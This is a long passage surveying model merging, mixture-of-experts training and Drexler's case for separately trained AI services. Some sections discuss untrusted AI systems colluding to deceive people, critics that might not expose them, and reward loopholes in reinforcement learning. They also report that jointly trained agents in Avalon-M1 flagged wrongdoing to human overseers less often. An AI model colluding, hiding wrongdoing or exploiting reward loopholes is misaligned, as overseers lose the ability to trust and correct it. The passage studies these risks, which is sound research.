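Khan and colleagues measured this on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that picks an answer to a multiple-choice question in one pass. They trained a general version and four specialists, each with one extra kind of training example: renamed answer options, requests to a human resources department, texts containing misleading instructions, or long texts padded with filler. They added the specialists' changes to the general version in various ways and measured how much of each specialist's gain remained. At 100 percent, the merged model matches the specialist on that specialist's skill, and at 0 percent it is no better than the general version.

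| Method | Average share of the four gains kept | Change in general accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a quarter of each change (averaging) | 52% | +1.7 |
| Add half of each change | 75% | +1.1 |
| Add each change in full | 42% | −9.0 |
| TIES | 64% | +1.5 |
| Joint training, two runs | 120% and 116% | +0.3 and +0.9 |

TIES, a published merging method, keeps only the largest entries of each change, finds the dominant sign for each weight, and averages the entries with that sign. The 75 percent figure is somewhat optimistic, because Khan and colleagues chose the setting by trying several on the test questions.

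Joint training can keep more than 100 percent because it uses all the specialists' extra examples, and some of those examples help with the other skills. Merging also has to work with noisy changes. When Khan and colleagues retrained the renamed-options specialist with other random seeds, the repeats shared only about 3 percent of the squared length of its change, so the skill must come mostly from that small part.

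These figures come from one small model and synthetic data, and they are very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for averaging of 38 to 64 percent. Other studies of supervised training found similar results. *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* (2026) reports that merging five separately trained domain adapters, by averaging or by two other methods, gave worse results than its single jointly trained adapter. Less gradient conflict during joint training was also associated with cleaner merges.

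*Mostly Reading* (2026) compares merged and jointly trained adapters that hold the contents of documents. With 16 or more adapters, the merges did little better than a random adapter on fill-in-the-blank questions (differences of −0.037 to +0.063), while joint training beat it by 0.164 to 0.237. But with only two adapters from the same domain, joint training did worse than the random adapter by 0.242.

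### Merging after reinforcement learning on different rewards

Joint training is harder when the parts need different kinds of reward. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, describe a model that serves more than 200 internal applications at a company. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with supervised learning on all their data at once. The resulting model was about as good in each area as a model trained on that area alone, so they saw no reason to separate the training at that stage.

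They then used reinforcement learning with three rewards, for general answer quality, following instructions and calling software functions correctly. Each reward had a loophole. The model could raise its quality score with longer answers, satisfy the instruction checks with nearly empty answers, or gain reward by calling a function whenever it was in doubt. They trained a separate copy of the model on each reward, which let them fix each loophole on its own, and then merged the three copies.

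| Model | Quality on company requests | Instruction following | Function calls, English | Function calls, Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared starting point | 66.0 | 0.787 | 68.6 | 58.2 |
| Specialist for that column | 70.7 | 0.827 | 72.3 | 66.7 |
| Merge of the three specialists | 69.6 | 0.799 | 72.3 | 66.0 |
| Joint training on all three rewards | 70.3 | 0.770 | 70.4 | 60.9 |
| Joint training after general training, with 1.7 times the budget | 70.5 | 0.786 | 72.1 | 65.3 |

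Joint training from the shared starting point made instruction following worse and improved function calls in Russian much less than the merge did. It came close to the merge only with the larger budget and a starting point already trained on the general reward. Zhu and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning on one subject tended to help with others, so the conflict here probably comes from differences between the rewards.

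The merge kept nearly all of the gain on function calls but only about 30 percent of the gain on instruction following. The result also depended on the merging order, because the method combines two copies at a time. When Tsymboi and colleagues merged the function-calling specialist last, the English function-call score averaged 67.8, below the shared starting point. They tried all three orders and kept the best one. This selection partly took the place of a joint loss, and it may make the merge look slightly better than it would on new tests.

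### Branches that are too specialised to merge

Merging can fail badly when each copy of a model is trained on only one subject. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on code, then combined their weights in different proportions. As the code copy's share grew, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from about 85 percent to below 50 percent. No mixture came close to matching both the mathematics copy on mathematics and the code copy on code.

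Merging a specialist that gave short, direct answers with one that reasoned at length failed in a different way. A useful merged model would use whichever style the prompt asked for, but this one mostly used the style of the specialist with the larger share in the merge, regardless of the prompt. Kim and colleagues attribute both failures to the distance between the copies. Separate training moves each copy to a different region of weight space, and models on the straight line between them perform poorly.

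To address this, the developers trained each copy on 70 percent data from its own subject and 30 percent from the other. The merged models then did well on both subjects over a wide range of merging proportions, and the two answering styles stayed distinct. The full method repeats this in rounds, each starting from the previous round's merged model. The developers also adjust each copy's mix of data according to how the merged models perform. In tests with two base models, this gave a better average score than the other merging methods.

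The specialists fit together better because they are trained less independently, but this weakens the separation of objectives. Each copy now trains on a loss that includes other subjects, and after the first round it starts from weights that the other copies helped to shape.

Another approach freezes the specialists and trains only a connection between them. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) inserts a small trainable matrix *G* between all the *A* matrices of a collection of LoRA adapters, which read the input, and all their *B* matrices, which change the output. If *G* is the identity matrix, the adapters' outputs are added together. Entries of *G* that link different adapters let one adapter's response to the input affect another's output. The adapters were trained separately, but *G* can learn useful connections only from a loss on the combined model.

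### Experts that a router combines

Mixture-of-experts layers can also join separately trained parts without merging all their weights. Each part becomes an expert, and the router's weights sum to one, so the combined output can't grow with each added part as it does when adapter outputs are summed.

Separately trained experts can still give the wrong output when joined. Suppose the original expert outputs 0, the target is 1, and a new expert trains beside the original, with each weighted 0.5. The new expert has to learn to output 2. If developers then run two such experts beside the original with equal weights, the output is about 1.33. The output is right only if the original expert keeps its weight of 0.5, which the separate training runs can't ensure.

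An early version for language models, *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024), solved this by training everything together at the end. It first trained three copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model separately, one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. Each copy improved in its own field and often got worse elsewhere. The mathematics copy rose from 14.7 to 39.5 percent on grade-school mathematics problems but fell from 58.5 to 37.1 percent on trivia questions.

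Sukhbaatar and colleagues then turned the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original model into four experts per layer, averaged the attention layers and all other parameters, and added a new router. They wrote that nothing had yet optimised the parts to work together, and they hoped that a small amount of joint training would make a large difference. They trained the complete model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens, compared with about 450 billion in the separate runs. The result did better on every task than keeping the four models separate and averaging their predictions. This final stage trained all the experts on one loss, so they no longer had separate objectives.

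Training experts separately can still be worthwhile if joint training follows. *FPMoE* (Pham, Lang and Le-Cong, 2026) trained one expert each on Haskell, OCaml and Scala, then added an expert that always runs and trained everything together. The finished model solved 14.8 percent of programming tasks on average. When all experts instead started as copies of one model trained on all three languages, it solved 11.6 percent. A single model trained on the same mixture solved 5.5 percent, but it had half as many active parameters.

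The choice of starting model for the expert that always runs mattered even more. This expert normally started as a model trained on all three languages. When it started as the general base model instead, the finished system solved only 3.5 percent of the tasks, even after joint training. So a short joint stage does not always fix parts that fit together badly at the start.

### FlexOlmo and experts that train beside a public one

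A final joint stage requires all the training data in one place, which is impossible if the data belong to organisations that may not share them. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the joint stage with the following method:

1. They trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text.
2. Each data owner copied the public model's feed-forward networks and trained the copy as a new expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The original networks ran beside it as a second expert. The public expert and all the shared layers stayed frozen.
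3. Each owner also trained its own expert's row of the router.
4. To join the experts, the developers put them side by side and stacked the router rows.

Each expert and its router row have a strictly separate objective, because only the loss on their owner's data changes them. Other owners' experts are absent from the training run, so they can't affect the gradient. The experts also tend to be compatible, because each learned to work with the same public expert.

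In a test with four experts, the combined model averaged 46.7 over eight groups of benchmarks. When each owner's expert was trained without the public expert beside it, and nothing else changed, the average dropped to 38.8 and the mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

The router rows have a similar problem, because each owner's row is trained against the public expert's row but never against the rows of other owners. Shi and colleagues compensated by lowering every private expert's score by a constant, so that a private expert has to beat the public one by some margin. This raised the average from 45.8 to 46.7. Optionally tuning the router on public text that resembles the private data raised it further to 47.8.

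An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on all the data reached 51.5 but used about twice as much computation. With equal computation, and therefore half the data, it reached 46.3. Separate training thus loses several points if everyone can pool their data and provide the extra computation, and little or nothing otherwise.

Training experts separately makes it easy to withdraw data. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but stayed about as good at unrelated tasks. A jointly trained expert would be much harder to remove cleanly, because the other experts would have adapted to its output.

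*Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), a post by Ai2, the institute behind FlexOlmo, describes a Danish project that adopted FlexOlmo's design. Hospitals, universities and companies in Denmark hold text they often can't share. But each FlexOlmo expert is as large as a complete model, so a system with many experts quickly becomes too big for these organisations' machines.

Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, reduced the combined model's size by replacing most experts with low-rank adapters on the public expert. They made each adapter without new training, by subtracting the public expert's weights from a finished FlexOlmo expert and keeping only the strongest components of the difference. With a suitable rank for each expert, the combined model scored 47.2 on average with 10.8 billion parameters, compared with 45.5 for full-size experts with 33.3 billion. Reasoning benchmarks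 needed higher ranks than knowledge benchmarks.

Surprisingly, a compressed copy beats the original, possibly because compression removes parts of each expert's change that interfere with the others. But Pirchert and colleagues chose the ranks by performance on the benchmarks they reported, so some of the gain may be luck.

### BAR and skills learned after pretraining

FlexOlmo adds knowledge during pretraining, but turning a pretrained model into an assistant takes further training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to this later training with a three-stage method called BAR. They started from a finished assistant with 7 billion parameters and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use (calling outside software) and safety.

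In the first stage, each expert trains separately beside a frozen "anchor" expert that holds the original assistant's feed-forward networks. The mathematics and code experts go through mid-training (more text prediction on material from their domain), supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with answers that software can check. The tool-use and safety experts get only supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, the developers put the five experts into one model and average any shared layers that changed during the separate runs. In the third stage, they train only the router, using 5 percent of the supervised data from all the domains.

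The overall score is the average of seven categories. The table shows it along with four of them.

| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original assistant | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Retraining on everything, including mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
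| Experts trained as fully independent models, then a router | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Averaging the weights of whole models after mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |

Averaging whole models after mid-training practically destroyed their performance, which Morrison and colleagues attribute to how far the models had moved apart. Without mid-training, the averaged model scored 36.9. Experts trained as fully independent models had higher peak scores in mathematics and tool use than BAR's experts, but performed worse overall when combined.

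The comparison with retraining favours BAR because BAR is larger. The retrained models are ordinary networks with 7 billion parameters, whereas BAR has five experts of that size and normally runs all of them. BAR also reduced the original assistant's general chat score from 48.9 to 38.7, while full retraining reduced it to 43.2. BAR's advantage comes when developers change something later.

To test this, Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with one trained with newer data and reinforcement learning. The combined model's code score rose by 16.5 points, and every other category changed by less than 2 points. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13 points and left the other categories almost unchanged. After each replacement, only the router needed more training, whereas full retraining would have had to process the data for all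 the domains again.

### Where the experts depend on each other again

BAR's results also show which parts of a network are hard to train separately, starting with the layers at its two ends. Tool use requires new special tokens, which the embedding layer has to turn into lists of numbers and the next-token head has to output. An expert in the middle of the network can't change either layer. With both layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 it started from. When the developers let both layers train, it scored 46.4.

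Reinforcement learning also required training the attention layers, as the mathematics expert's reward did not improve when the shared layers stayed frozen. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which feed-forward networks can hold, but that later training changes behaviour in ways that involve attention. They therefore trained all the shared layers during the reinforcement learning stage. The mathematics and code losses then each changed a separate copy of the attention layers.

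Averaging these copies produces attention layers that no expert trained with. The tool-use and safety runs never changed attention, so if all four copies count equally, only a quarter of the mathematics run's change remains. This did no measurable harm, as the mathematics score was 55.8 for the expert alone and 56.2 in the combined model. Averaging may work in BAR because the shared layers stay frozen during mid-training, when whole models diverge most.

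The experts' training data overlap as well. When Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned a mathematics expert only on mathematics, it scored 15.7 for chat and 25.8 overall, compared with 40.9 and 36.8 when they mixed in general data. As in Kim and colleagues' merges, a separately trained part is easier to join to the others if its own objective already covers some of what the combined model has to do.

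Each expert keeps its own objective, but the third stage trains the router on one loss over examples from every domain, so whoever runs that stage needs data from all of them. FlexOlmo can avoid this requirement, but then the rows of its router are never trained against each other.

Finally, the model performs well only when most of its experts run at the same time. With four of the five active for each token, the overall score was 48.2, close to the 49.1 with all five. With three it was 36.8, and with one it was 31.1, about the same as the original assistant. The mathematics score dropped from 55.1 with four experts to 19.5 with three. If the experts were independent specialists, a mathematics problem should need little more than the mathematics expert and the anchor. The drop may have occurred because each expert was always trained together with the anchor, and the router could leave out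 one of the pair when fewer experts are active.

The anchor is the hardest part to replace because every expert learned to work with that particular version. Developers who upgrade the anchor have to retrain all the other experts.

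## Separately trained AI services compared with parts of one network

Developers trained BAR's experts one at a time, but each expert works only inside one network, next to the anchor it trained with. A service is more independent. One team trains and tests it for a bounded task, and other systems use it only through its inputs and outputs. A machine translation service, for example, receives text in one language and returns text in another.

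### Drexler's case for services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers could reach very broad AI capabilities by combining many services, without building one general agent. End-to-end training seems to be an obstacle to this plan. Engineers usually build complex products from components with different functions, but the parts of a network trained end to end don't correspond to distinct tasks. If this kind of training scaled to very broad abilities, developers might be unable to identify what a component does, separate it from the rest, or train and test it intensively.

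Drexler expected end-to-end training to remain a tool for bounded tasks. For a single game, developers can choose an objective and train everything on it. For a system that holds conversations, drives cars and does AI research, it is unclear which inputs, architecture and objective would train every task well. Drexler also argued that parts learn more when their training isn't confined to one application. Children rarely chase balls into the road but often chase them on playgrounds. A driving system trained only on roads would have few examples of children chasing balls, whereas a separately trained model of human behaviour could learn from playgrounds and then serve many systems.

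Separate objectives matter most in Drexler's argument about safety. Suppose people want help from very capable question-answering systems that they don't trust and that might cooperate to deceive them. Drexler proposes having several different systems suggest answers and others look for flaws, so that proposers and critics have "independent and adversarial objectives". One honest critic can expose a deceptive answer, so deception requires every critic to cooperate. Each system would also have no memory of earlier problems and receive only information relevant to its task. If developers instead rewarded critics whenever users accepted the proposed answer, training would not reinforce finding flaws.

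Drexler did not treat the experts in a mixture-of-experts model as services. He discussed translation models with experts, and expected a chemistry module to draw on mathematics and a module for the history of chemistry to draw on general history too. He predicted that developers would divide expertise softly, for efficiency and not to restrict what any part can do. Researchers later found mixed topics in OLMoE's experts, which fits this prediction.

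### What only the service has

The three ways in which parts influence each other separate a service from an expert:

| Influence | Expert in a standard language model | Separately developed service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | The prediction loss of the whole model changes it | Only the loss that its developers chose changes it |
| Activations | It exchanges lists of numbers with shared layers | It exchanges text, images or commands with other systems |
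| Selection | Developers keep or discard the whole model | Developers and customers can keep or discard it by itself |

A service has its own loss and its own tests. For example, developers can train a translator only on pairs of sentences, and an outsider can test it by comparing its output with human translations. Nobody can test an expert in Kimi K3 this way, because there are no known correct values for the 3,584 numbers it outputs.

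The service's interface also keeps other developers from training it. The makers of a travel app can train their app on the translations it receives, but they have no access to the translator's parameters. Even with access, they could not backpropagate through the translated text, because words are discrete and a loss has no derivative with respect to them. Text therefore works like a stop-gradient between the two systems. A new version of the translator can still make the app worse if its translations differ from those the app was trained on.

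### Services built on one model

Since 2019, most language services have come from foundation models, large models that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that the report neglected foundation models and gave the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

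Drexler has since acknowledged that he imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas one language model can translate, summarise and write code. He thinks this makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a task with fine-tuning and instructions. He also concedes that language models weaken the earlier argument that building broad abilities into one system would be too complex, but he does not consider it defeated.

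How separate two AI services are depends on how developers make them. If the services differ only in their instructions, they use the same parameters and neither has a separate objective. If each has its own adapter on a frozen model, the adapters have separate objectives and the services share the rest. If each starts as a full copy of the model, its later training is separate, but both copies still begin with everything the model learned in pretraining, including its mistakes.

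Shared pretraining can weaken Drexler's plan to have some AI systems criticize the proposals of others. The 2019 report lists similarity between systems, such as a shared history, among the conditions that make collusion easier. Drexler answers that developers can make copies of a language model different through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and instructions, and need not let them communicate or keep memories. But if a proposer and a critic both learned the same false claim in pretraining, the critic will probably accept it even without collusion.

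### Training several models on one reward

Models with separate parameters that communicate through text can still share an objective, because reinforcement learning doesn't need to backpropagate through text. As in the policy gradient for reasoning and answers, each model's update requires only the probability of its own output and a reward. If several models get the same reward, they train on a common objective even though no gradient passes between them.

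Suppose one model searches for evidence and finds it 60 percent of the time. A second model answers the question and is right 90 percent of the time with the evidence and 30 percent without it. The reward is 1 for a right answer. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the searcher's log-odds of finding the evidence is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.144, so training improves the search. If the second model is right half the time with or without the evidence, the gradient is zero and the search doesn't improve. If the evidence lowers the second model's accuracy from 50 to 40 percent, the gradient is −0.024 and training makes the searcher find the evidence less often. A reward of 1 for finding the evidence would give a gradient of 0.24 in all three cases. As with the blended loss for experts, one part's behaviour can reverse the direction in which another part trains.

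Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained systems of this kind in *NeuroMAS*. Each node is a LoRA adapter on the same frozen model and has no assigned role. It receives the question and the messages from earlier nodes, and a reward for the final answer trains every adapter. With a base model of 0.6 billion parameters, a three-node system beat a single adapter with the same total number of parameters on all six tests. For example, it scored 44.1 percent against 24.5 percent on physics questions, and 30.5 percent against 17.7 percent on programming. The three-node system runs the model three times per question, which could explain part of the gain. On algebra, however, the NeuroMAS systems did better even when the single adapter could make the same number of attempts.

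When Lu and colleagues trained all the nodes together from scratch, accuracy on a navigation task fell as they added nodes. With the same reward, accuracy rose steadily when they trained a small system first and then added nodes to it.

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave each role its own complete model. One model decides whether to search further, a second searches and a third writes the answer. The usual method scores each attempt relative to the average and spread of the rewards for all attempts at the question, then gives that score to everything the models wrote in the attempt. This goes wrong when a model is active mainly in certain attempts.

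Suppose nine of ten attempts succeed, and the search model is active once in a successful attempt and once in the failed one. The average reward is 0.9 and the spread is 0.3, so the search model's scores are +0.33 and −3, and on balance training makes its outputs less likely. Feng and colleagues instead use the average and spread of only the attempts in which a model was active, which gives scores of +1 and −1. The table shows the average accuracy on seven sets of search questions with Qwen2.5-7B.

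| Arrangement | Usual scores | Scores per role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model does everything | 42.1 | – |
| Three roles, shared parameters | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Three separate models | 28.0 | 43.8 |

With the usual scores, the three separate models stopped calling the search model, which Feng and colleagues attribute to unstable gradients. Separate parameters made joint training more fragile here. When each role had its own score, the separate models did best, but beat one model alone by only 1.7 points.

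Many developers avoid the problem by training one part at a time. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the cheapest and most common approach is to train only the orchestrator, the model that assigns subtasks, and freeze the models that carry them out. The frozen models keep their previous objectives, and the orchestrator adapts to these models.

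*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses neither separate objectives nor separate parameters. One model with 120 billion parameters acts as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, which differ only in their instructions, tools and messages. The model is trained on everything they write, with a single reward for the group's result. Average scores on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent during training. A single agent that could write as much text as the whole group recovered about four fifths of the group's advantage. The main benefit of the group was therefore speed, as it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

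The groups also reviewed their own work more often, with the share of runs that included a review rising from 40 to 67 percent. But in tests where agents came across wrongdoing, they reported it to human overseers less often in two of three scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack. The agents still almost always refused to take part. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. If they are right, shared rewards can produce critics that catch errors for the group without producing critics that report the group, and Drexler's plan for untrusted systems requires the second kind.

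### Selection by overall results

Services trained on their own losses still face selection. Drexler describes training algorithms as competing for developers' approval, which determines whether they survive, and notes that AI systems can best avoid being scrapped by providing valuable services. Such selection keeps services separate if buyers judge each one on its own task. But if a company tries many combinations and keeps the best, it selects for services that work well together, as happens when developers choose adapters in pairs.

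Rewarding each service only when it is chosen causes a different problem. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal, 2026) studies systems in which a router picks one of several agents' outputs and only the chosen agent is rewarded. This trains each agent to maximise its own reward, which differs from the system's result by the reward the agent takes from its competitors.

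Suppose agent A is right 60 percent of the time, agent B is right 90 percent of the time, and the router picks each half the time. Each agent earns a reward of 1 when it is picked and right, and 0 otherwise. The system is right 75 percent of the time. Agent A then learns a writing style that makes the router pick it 60 percent of the time. A's average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.36 and B's falls from 0.45 to 0.36. By increasing its own reward, A has lowered the system's accuracy from 75 to 72 percent.

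Giving both agents the system's reward corrects the direction of training, but each agent's updates then also reflect random variation in the other agent's output. Ben-Gal reduces this noise by subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own output. In a nine-agent experiment, agents trained with such a signal learned faster than those trained on the plain shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate.

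### How many examples each approach needs

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue for parts with their own tests in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They start from the difficulty of verifying a very reliable system. To verify that a system fails at most once in *N* cases, testers need on the order of *N* examples, because a much smaller test will usually contain no failures whether or not the system is good enough.

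Parts can reduce this number when a failure requires several of them to fail together. Suppose a car misses a dangerous vehicle only if three parts fail at once, and call their failure rates *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃*. If an earlier failure makes the next part at most *c* times as likely to fail, then:

chance of all three failing ≤ c³ × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

With failure rates of one in a million and *c* = 1.1, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. According to a bound in the paper, about 23 million examples with no failure in any part are enough to establish this limit with 99 percent confidence. Testing the whole system directly would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ examples.

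The main question is how independently the parts fail. Suppose fog affects both camera and radar, so that the camera fails half the time when the radar does. If each fails once in a million cases, they fail together once in two million, rather than the once in a trillion expected if their failures were independent. Likewise, if Drexler's proposers and critics come from one pretrained model, testing each alone may greatly overstate how reliable they are together. Training the parts separately also requires correct answers for every part, whereas end-to-end training requires them only for the final output.

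Later theoretical work studies how many examples are needed to train a model that applies the same function several times in a row, as when it solves a problem step by step. Some training examples show every step, so each step has its own target, and others show only the question and the final answer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps when the examples show every step. With final answers alone, it can grow as much as linearly with the number of steps. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that learning from final answers can also be computationally hard even when learning a single step is easy.

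*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves a limit on the disadvantage of end-to-end training. For *M* steps, end-to-end training reaches an error rate of ε with at most about 40*M*/ε times as many examples as step-by-step training needs to reach ε/24. For ten steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the factor is 40,000, so the guarantee is very loose. All these results concern one repeated function, whereas services usually do different jobs.

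### When joint training breaks down

Joint training can also fail when data are plentiful. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, stacked modules of 94 parameters each, which only had to pass on one of ten possible inputs unchanged. One module learned this easily, but each additional module multiplied the training effort by about ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs failed to finish within a billion gradient computations. An untrained module scrambles both the signal going forward and the gradient coming back, so no module gets a useful gradient until the others work.

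In a second experiment, an agent had to plan five moves across a small board. One module learned to predict the effects of moves, and the other learned to choose them. Joint training succeeded in only 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the agent learned to turn in place because this avoided penalties. Each module learned perfectly when trained alone, and training the prediction module on random moves before training the choice module fixed the problem.

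These problems are deliberately artificial, as Glasmachers acknowledges, and the stacked modules lacked the shortcuts that current networks use to add a layer's input to its output. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and developers train such models on one loss, so depth alone doesn't prevent joint training. The planning example is more relevant to current networks, because its difficulty comes from two parts that each need the other to work first. Lu and colleagues' larger systems also did better when grown from a small trained one.

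### Good parts that make a poor whole

Joint training has one advantage that separate tests can't replace. As Glasmachers points out, every step of end-to-end training optimizes for the final goal, so developers don't have to invent a measure for each part. Such a measure can be wrong. In the example of the searcher and the answering model, a reward for the search alone would keep improving the search by that measure even when the evidence it found made the answers worse.

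Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula allows for this. In it, a system's failure rate is at most twice the sum of its modules' failure rates, plus the chance that the system fails although every module worked. They assume that this chance is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. But it also includes failures caused by modules that pass their tests but don't fit together, and testing the modules one by one can't measure it.

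Measuring or perfecting one part of a system can also take a lot of data without improving the whole. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of functions that differ in many details but all give the same result when applied twice. Learning the function can take arbitrarily many examples, even though learning the end result takes none.

Testing language models individually can miss gains that appear only when they work together. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained models to discuss a question over several rounds, with a reward that counted both a model's own answer and everyone's later answers. Working alone on school mathematics problems, the trained models got 60.4 and 61.1 percent right, compared with 60.9 percent for the untrained model, so a buyer who tested each model separately would have seen no reason to prefer the trained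 ones. But three models trained on a different task, language inference, improved from 67.7 to 72.0 percent on the mathematics problems over three rounds of discussion, while three untrained models fell to 64.0 percent.

Park and colleagues use a simple game to explain why training one model at a time may not produce cooperation. Two models answer in two rounds. In the first, a model can answer in the usual way, which earns 0.6 on average, or share an unfinished idea, which earns 0.45. If both share, each earns 1 in the second round, and otherwise each earns 0.6. With a fixed partner that shares 30 percent of the time, sharing earns 1.17 in total and answering in the usual way earns 1.2, so the model learns not to share. If both models share, each earns 1.45 in total. Two models that train together can reach this outcome, because the more often one shares, the more the other earns by sharing.

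When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the best tenth of 12,800 recorded discussions, its accuracy in the second round fell by 11 points.

However, joint training requires someone who controls all the models. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) notes that co-training assumes a fixed team, whereas models that work together over a network often have different owners. It considers it more pressing to get models to cooperate with partners they never trained with. The transfer from language inference to mathematics doesn't show whether models can do this, because all three models had received the same training.
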